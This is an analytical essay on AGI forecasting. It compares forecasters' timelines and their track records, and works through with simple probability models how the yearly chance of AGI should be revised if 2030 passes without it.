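The forecasters are predicting different things, but this explains only part of the difference in their dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that in February 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Lifland's August median would therefore move only to about 2032 if it were for superintelligence instead of the Automated Coder, which is still 25 years before the expert panel's median.

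The panel's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The forecast is for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists. Price, availability and slow agreement could add a few years to the forecast, but they are unlikely to add 25.

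Most of the gap seems to be a real disagreement about what happens after AI masters coding. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but expected AGI only around mid-century. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that masters software to soon be able to do the research needed to master everything else. The panellists apparently expect the step from software to everything else to take decades.

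Forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder are 26 months apart, but the dates by which they give it a 90% chance of arriving are 40 years apart. They disagree much more about how long automating coding could take if it doesn't happen soon than about when it will probably happen.

### An early peak and a long tail

A single date leaves out much of Lifland's forecast. His median for the arrival of an Automated Coder is January 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that one will still not exist in October 2070. The median wait is under three and a half years, but the average is at least six because the slowest tenth of outcomes take more than 44 years.

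The long tail in Lifland's forecast comes partly from distrust of his own model. He moved the forecast later to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead made a similar correction. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

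Forecasts on the Metaculus question that Anthony (2020) posed have the same lopsided shape. In late October 2025 the median was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028, less than five years before the median, and another quarter after June 2045, twelve years after it. Forethought's essay includes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026 he considered 2028 the most likely year for such AI to arrive but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he put some probability on dates after 2050.

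We can't tell from a long tail whether the hazard rate (the yearly chance that a milestone arrives if it hasn't already) falls over time. The next table converts the published percentiles into an average hazard rate for each milestone.

| Forecast | Near future | Next period | Distant future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | 43% until November 2027 | 49% until April 2030 | Not stated |
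| Halstead, Automated Coder | 25% until January 2029 | 14% until January 2035 | 4.5% until January 2050 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | 18% until January 2030 | 3.9% until October 2070 | Not stated |
| Ord, transformative AI | 4.4% until early 2031 | 6.5% until 2038 | 1.8% until 2126 |
| Expert panel, AGI | 1.7% until 2039 | 2.6% until 2065 | 2.0% until 2100 |

Only Lifland and Halstead clearly expect the yearly odds of AGI arriving to fall around the end of this decade. Halstead's decline is gradual, as we should expect from someone unsure when growth will slow. Ord's odds are no lower in the early and mid-2030s than now, and fall only later. The expert panel's forecast barely has a peak, and it makes AGI slightly more likely to arrive in an average year of the 2040s than in an average year before 2039.

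The fall in the AI Futures forecasts isn't independent support for "this decade or bust" either, because it results partly from the forecasters accepting the argument's premises. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, and their model includes both slowdowns.

### Ord's case for broad forecasts

Ord thinks the debate between short and long timelines is mostly a mistake, and that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of years. His main reason is that well-informed experts still disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that experts whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to understand the question better. Those experts also come from different fields and know things that no single person can assess.

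His other reason is that the experts' forecasts are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves rose early, had a long tail and overlapped a good deal. In a summary Epoch AI made that year, every estimate had at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% points. Ord puts 80% of his probability between 3 and 100 years from March 2026.

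A proponent of "this decade or bust" can accept all this, because a broad distribution can still peak in the present decade, as Ord's does. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance within three years and about 20% within five, with a median of twelve. That averages 3.3 percentage points a year until 2029, about 5 a year from then until 2031, and 4.3 a year from then until 2038. A lognormal curve through his 10% and 50% points peaks at the end of 2029. Ord's forecast is therefore close to Aschenbrenner's claim about the most likely year, but it gives this decade only about a one-in-five chance.

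Ord's argument from disagreement works well against certainty but is less helpful for deciding how much probability this decade should get. Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of AGI this decade at 60% and 5%. Their average is 32.5%, far more than a sceptic would accept. Following Ord's advice also means judging whose opinions to include. Replying to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He said deferring to other experts would make his forecast only a little longer.

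Experts also deserve equal weight only if their forecasts have been about equally good. We can now check some of them.

### Most forecasters were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

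| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
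| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low. He blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also overlooked the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models barely score can be close to being solved.

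The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years before that median. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

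Forecasters remained cautious despite recent experience. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the length of task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

But the errors weren't all in the same direction. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached only 81%. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic, though his range allowed for a lower figure. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

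The misses in the table are also not fully independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming and lengthened the tasks AI could do, so a forecaster who missed that one change got several questions wrong. Eighteen months of fast progress could be a temporary surge or the start of a lasting trend.

Forecasters seem to follow such surges. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), Todd was the only forecaster in its data who moved an AGI forecast earlier during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts largely because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected over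 a few months. The Metaculus median has moved more than three years earlier since October 2025. Forecasts that change this much in a year are probably less certain than the forecasters think.

### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Because the scenario contains many dated figures, the project can compare its pace with real progress. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, developments that take nine months in the scenario take a year in reality.

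In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace at about 65%. They raised their estimate to about 75% by July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. If the pace stayed at 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, while a 60% pace would delay it until early 2028.

The measures behind the average differed widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 reached about $20 billion, exceeding the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also had its leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

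The task lengths METR measured rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the authors' published curve, which contained an error. In February, the authors' preferred method of averaging gave an overall figure of 58–66%, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A pace somewhat below 100% is close to what most of the scenario's team expected. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and one of them suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

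On one measure, progress may be ahead of *AI 2027*. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This depends on METR's tentative judgement that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they report. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the median colleague would give up 30% of a team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep current AI rather than return to the older GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies AI makes a researcher only about 1.3 times as fast. The full benefit must be larger, because the comparison is with an older AI rather than none, but Anthropic's staff had reported a twelvefold boost.

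### Aschenbrenner's predictions

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner gave dates for several predictions about AI capabilities, and three reviews have since graded them. *Retrospective Book Review* covers them up to autumn 2025. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main claims as of mid-2026, with three on track, one wrong and four undecided. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) concludes that his forecasts have mostly done well on technology and mostly badly on politics. The table updates their verdicts on capabilities.

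| Prediction | Due | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, on which the best model scored about 60% | Within one or two generations of models | Correct: GPT-5 scored 88% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% |
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025–26 | Correct on well-defined tasks: GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional work |
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Correct in mathematics |
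| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year for big tech companies | 2025–26 | Correct for OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
| AI agents that companies can use like remote workers begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely | 2027–28 | Undecided |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | Undecided |

This is a good record, especially since most forecasters erred in the other direction. A few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Aschenbrenner also expected models to improve by thinking about a problem for much longer. His revenue prediction looked likely to fail as late as March 2026, when the most generous estimate was about $60 billion. It still fails if he meant $100 billion for each company.

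The correct predictions are easier to test, though. Exam results can be checked against an answer key, while "outpacing graduates" at work includes dealing with colleagues, unclear instructions and months-long projects. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI and knew things that most forecasters didn't. His two most important predictions, the remote worker and the automated researcher, are still undecided.

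Opinion on the automated researcher has moved towards Aschenbrenner's view. The mid-2026 scorecard left the question open because no AI had shown it could carry out research alone from start to finish. Since then, the AI Futures Project has come to expect one in 2027, and Mowshowitz gives that almost even odds. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in 2024, and that description has held up well by his definition of AGI. More aggressive forecasts have done worse. Elon Musk, for example, predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

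### What fast progress confirms

The "this decade or bust" argument combines a prediction about the present with one about the 2030s, and the scores so far test only the first. For example, someone might start with equal confidence in three views: that AI progress is slow, that it is fast but will slow after 2030, and that it is fast and will stay fast. If the results of the past two years were four times as likely under either fast view as under the slow one, the probability that progress is fast now would rise from 67% to 89%. The two fast views would remain equally likely, because their predictions for 2026 were the same.

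The results therefore support short timelines in general. They raise the probability of AGI this decade but give no reason to expect a long wait if AGI doesn't arrive by then. Someone who expects a steady 20% chance of AGI each year has so far been as accurate as Aschenbrenner.

The way AI improved may even count slightly against the "bust". In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier by OpenAI. They were very unsure of this, but if they were right, much of the progress of 2025 came from training models to reason and use tools. *Retrospective Book Review* asks whether Aschenbrenner would deserve credit if his forecast for 2027 came true mainly through such "unhobbling". He would deserve credit for the date, but less for his reasoning from orders of magnitude to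 a slow 2030s. But reasoning models take a great deal of compute to train and run, so the progress of 2025 doesn't show that AI can keep improving without more compute.

Benchmark scores may also be weak evidence about AGI itself. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But a forecaster who thinks the tests leave out what makes most work difficult can expect rapid gains on them and still expect AGI to be far off, and high scores shouldn't change that forecaster's view much.

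Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to METR's findings. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that automated researchers could quickly produce AI that is better than experts at everything, because that may require data from fields where experiments are slow or results are hard to score. An acceleration inside Anthropic is no evidence about whether they could. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could see AI take over Anthropic's research in 2027 and still expect AGI around the middle of the century without contradicting themselves.

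## What should forecasters expect if 2030 passes without AGI?

If the fast growth in compute ends without AGI, forecasters who count in orders of magnitude of effective compute can update their old forecast. They remove the levels of compute that developers have already tried, scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%, and convert the result into years at the new, slower pace. The more probability they gave to the years that have just passed, the more the forecast has to change.

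### Updating after a miss

Let F(x) be the probability that AGI needs at most x OOMs more than today, and f(x) the probability per OOM. If developers have reached a level c without producing AGI, the probability per OOM beyond c becomes f(x)/(1 − F(c)). The hazard rate is then

h = f(c) · pace / (1 − F(c))

Two of the imaginary forecasters described earlier expected developers to cross 6 OOMs in five fast years, then 0.3 OOMs a year. One thought the requirement for AGI was equally likely to fall anywhere across 12 OOMs. The other used a bell curve centred 10 OOMs away, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. In the table, five years have passed without AGI.

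| | Even spread | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the fast years | 50% | 9% |
| Hazard rate just before the slowdown | 20% | 7.2% |
| Hazard rate just after it | 5% | 1.8% |
| Hazard rate ten years later, if there is still no AGI | 10% | 6.0% |
| Median date, as forecast at the start | Year 5 | Year 18.3 |
| Median date, as forecast at year 5 | Year 15 | Year 19.5 |

With the even spread, all the probability now lies in the remaining 6 OOMs. Their midpoint is 3 OOMs away, which takes ten years at the slow pace, so the median wait has grown from five years at the start to ten years now. With the bell curve, reaching 2030 without AGI removes only 9% of the probability. The median wait is still about 14.5 years, so the expected date moves by little more than a year.

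The hazard rate falls to a quarter of its old value in both cases, but it doesn't stay there. With the bell curve, it passes its earlier peak about 12 years after the slowdown, as developers approach the amount of compute that this forecaster always thought most likely to be needed. The "bust" lasts only if forecasters believe that each further OOM is no more likely to be enough than the last. Davidson's formula has this property because each failure slightly lowers the odds for the next OOM.

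### Who has to revise most

If a forecaster gave AGI a probability p of arriving in the fast years and it doesn't arrive, the probability of each later date is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). That factor is 1.1 if p was 9%, 2 if it was 50%, and 10 if it was 90%. For example, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder is January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070. If January 2030 passes without an Automated Coder, that 10% becomes 20%.

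New evidence can also make a forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should normally reduce its uncertainty, but might increase it if progress looked slow. Compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about what AGI needs corresponds to a wider range of arrival dates.

If 2030 passes without AGI, forecasters who thought that unlikely should also doubt their assumptions. Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in a theory that gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and 20% in a sceptical theory that gives it a 10% chance. The first theory gave a miss a 5% chance and the sceptical theory gave it 90%, so after a miss the forecaster's confidence in the first theory should fall from 80% to about 18%. A forecaster who only rescales the first theory's probabilities for later years, without losing confidence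 in the theory itself, will expect AGI too soon.

The same thing happens to the forecaster who gave 60% to compute being the obstacle and 40% to a missing insight. After five fast years without AGI, a missing insight becomes the more likely obstacle, at 53%. The hazard rate falls from about 11% to 4%, and the median moves from year 11 to about year 19.

Forecasters can lower their odds of AGI before 2030 ends. A commenter in one online debate suggested doing so as soon as scaling stops producing new abilities, reaches the limit of what companies can afford, or goes a year or two without a significant breakthrough. None of these has happened yet.

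### Why the early 2030s could still bring AGI

The calculation above is too strict because it rules out a level of compute as soon as developers reach it. According to a comment on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, developers will train models with 100 to 400 times the compute of those in use when it was written, probably in 2029–2031, before funding levels off. If that is right, some of the boom's largest models will be unfinished when 2030 ends, and developers will have had little time to improve the rest.

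Suppose that once developers have enough compute for AGI, they have a 50% chance of building it each year until they succeed. In the even-spread example, 22% of the probability remaining at year five is then on compute levels that developers have already reached.

| Years after the slowdown | Hazard rate without a delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
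| 3 | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 6.6% |

With the delay, the odds fall gradually, halving in about three years, and the median wait shortens from 10 years to 8.7.

The same reasoning led Nesov to put more probability on the early 2030s than on later years. If 2030 passes without AGI, his 2025 forecast implies about a 7% chance of AGI each year in the early 2030s and a median arrival year of about 2039.

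Chips will also keep improving. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd considers a case where production is limited by ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. World chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. The even-spread forecaster's hazard rate would then fall from 20% to 8–13%, and the median wait would be four to six years. In Todd's worse case, the research workforce also stops growing quickly and the same progress takes five to seven years, so the hazard rate is 6–8% and the median wait is six to nine years.

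Todd's own probabilities imply little drop in the annual chance of transformative AI after 2030. He gives a 40% chance to its arrival in the next few years and 30% to a later arrival before 2036. If the first scenario fails, the second rises to 50%. Assuming "the next few years" end with 2030, the annual chance is about 11% until then and 13% from 2031 to 2035. Anyone who uses these rough numbers should therefore expect the drop he describes to come in the mid-2030s.

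A late discovery could also have large effects quickly. Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that his doubts about continual learning made him pessimistic about the next few years but especially optimistic about the next few decades. Once models can learn on the job, every copy can share what the others have learned, so one AI could in effect learn every job in the economy. If someone discovers how to do this in 2034, the data centres built during the boom will be there to run the copies. But Patel thinks the world could stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s if the discovery doesn't come.

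### Delays that say little about difficulty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls by 2030. The scenario's possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs, limited access to compute, and a large drop in investment. Diminishing returns would be a good reason to think that AGI is harder than expected. A drop in investment would be weaker evidence, because developers would not have tried the levels of compute on which the forecast depended.

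Suppose investment collapses two years into the even-spread example and the pace immediately falls to 0.3 OOMs a year. By year five, developers have crossed 3.3 OOMs instead of 6. The median requirement, measured from the start, rises from 6 OOMs to about 7.7, rather than to the 9 it would have reached if they had crossed all 6 without AGI. The median wait from year five could still be longer, at 14.5 years if the slow pace continues, but it would be under four years if investors returned and restored the old pace. After a collapse, forecasters therefore have to predict whether investment will recover as well as how difficult AGI is.

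The absence of AGI could itself cause the collapse. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) reports that the data-centre operators CoreWeave and TeraWulf have issued high-risk "junk" debt, and that some lending relies on the rent technology companies pay for data centres. In it, the computer scientist David Bader warns that if AGI doesn't arrive on the expected timeline, losses could spread through several debt markets at once. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat a miss and the later pace of growth as independent. If AGI is late, funding is also more likely to be scarce, which makes a steep fall in the odds more plausible. *Bubble Politics* predicts less harm to the technology, with the core investments in AI progress surviving even if many shallower investors leave.

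War could have a similar effect. Todd cites a February 2025 Metaculus forecast that gave a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of the factories that make the world's leading AI chips. He expects progress to continue for a while on chips already installed, and thinks new American factories could resume supply within a couple of years. An invasion would lower the chance of AGI for several years, but it wouldn't be evidence that AGI is harder to build than forecasters had thought.

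Governments could agree to delay AGI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely.

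The yearly chance of AGI after a pause would depend on what the agreement had restricted. In *AI 2040*, governments hold back algorithmic research while the supply of compute keeps growing. If that agreement collapsed, researchers would have an enormous stock of chips for testing new ideas, so the yearly chance of AGI could jump well above today's. One reader preferred to restrict compute and let research continue more slowly, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Companies would then have to build the data centres first if the agreement collapsed.

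### Fast work and slow work

Todd thinks the years to 2030 are unusually crucial, so 80,000 Hours urges readers to consider changing careers to reduce the risks from AI. Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AGI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may undervalue projects that take many years, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or writing a book.

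Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. More generally, if the chance that AGI arrives first is q, a slow project has to be 1/(1 − q) times as valuable as the quick alternative to break even. That is 1.25 times as valuable at Ord's 20%, twice at 50%, and ten times at 90%. Ord's defence of slow work is therefore convincing on his own forecast, but much less so on forecasts that make early AGI very likely.

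Ord also concedes that few people work on AI safety now compared with how many may later, which makes immediate work more valuable. In his reply, Greenblatt added that AGI would be more dangerous if it came early, and that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if it comes late, while long-term work helps less if AGI comes soon. Ord's best answer is that by 2035 there may be different governments, different leading AI companies and a strong Chinese chip industry, so plans that depend on today's companies and politicians could lose much of their value.

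The expected fall in the odds is a reason to do urgent work first and start slow projects later. In the even-spread example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years of today, but only a 25% chance of arriving within five years of the slowdown. In the bell-curve example, the chance rises from 9% to 12%, so there is no reason to put off slow projects.

Todd's advice makes sense only if AGI has a substantial chance of arriving by about 2030 and people can influence the outcome in the time left. Ord's makes sense only if AGI has a substantial chance of arriving after slow projects have matured, and if some of those projects are much more valuable than the quick alternatives. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI this decade at 30–50% can accept both, and has good reason to want different people doing different kinds of work.

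### When a named year passes

Ord warns that when forecasters summarize a broad forecast as a single year, and that year passes without AGI, people will dismiss the forecasters and perhaps everyone associated with them. He expects this to begin in 2027, because many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

The risk is especially high for anyone who names a most likely year. Even if Kokotajlo's probabilities from early 2026 are exactly right, there is an almost three-in-four chance that 2028, his most likely year for AI to match top experts, will pass without such AI. An *AI 2027* co-author defended naming a most likely year as long as forecasters are open about doing so, but few people who hear the date will also hear the explanation. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before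 2040. That statement would still be reasonable if 2030 passed without AGI.

A financial crash would make the loss of trust worse. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that if the bubble bursts, people will treat talk of AGI and its dangers as a sales pitch. It also argues that a bubble would mean large language models can't be a quick path to AGI. That doesn't follow, because the same essay accepts that AI could transform the world while the companies that build it fail to capture the profits, so investors could lose their money even if the technology works.

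*Bubble Politics* points out that many AI experts earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others expected, so the policies they support are vulnerable if the public mood changes. Governments would be wrong to stop preparing then. In the four years after the slowdown, the length of a US presidential term, AGI still has a 20% chance of arriving in the even-spread example and a 9% chance in the bell-curve example.

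The "this decade or bust" argument implies that if 2030 passes without AGI, forecasters who gave 2027–2030 a high probability because growth in compute couldn't last should give 2031–2034 a lower one, unless that growth has continued or AI has taken over much of the research. One sceptic, who gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, complains that almost nobody will work on decades-long plans because they expect AGI sooner. The sceptic fears that in a few years the same people will say "This time for sure!" and continue to neglect such plans.
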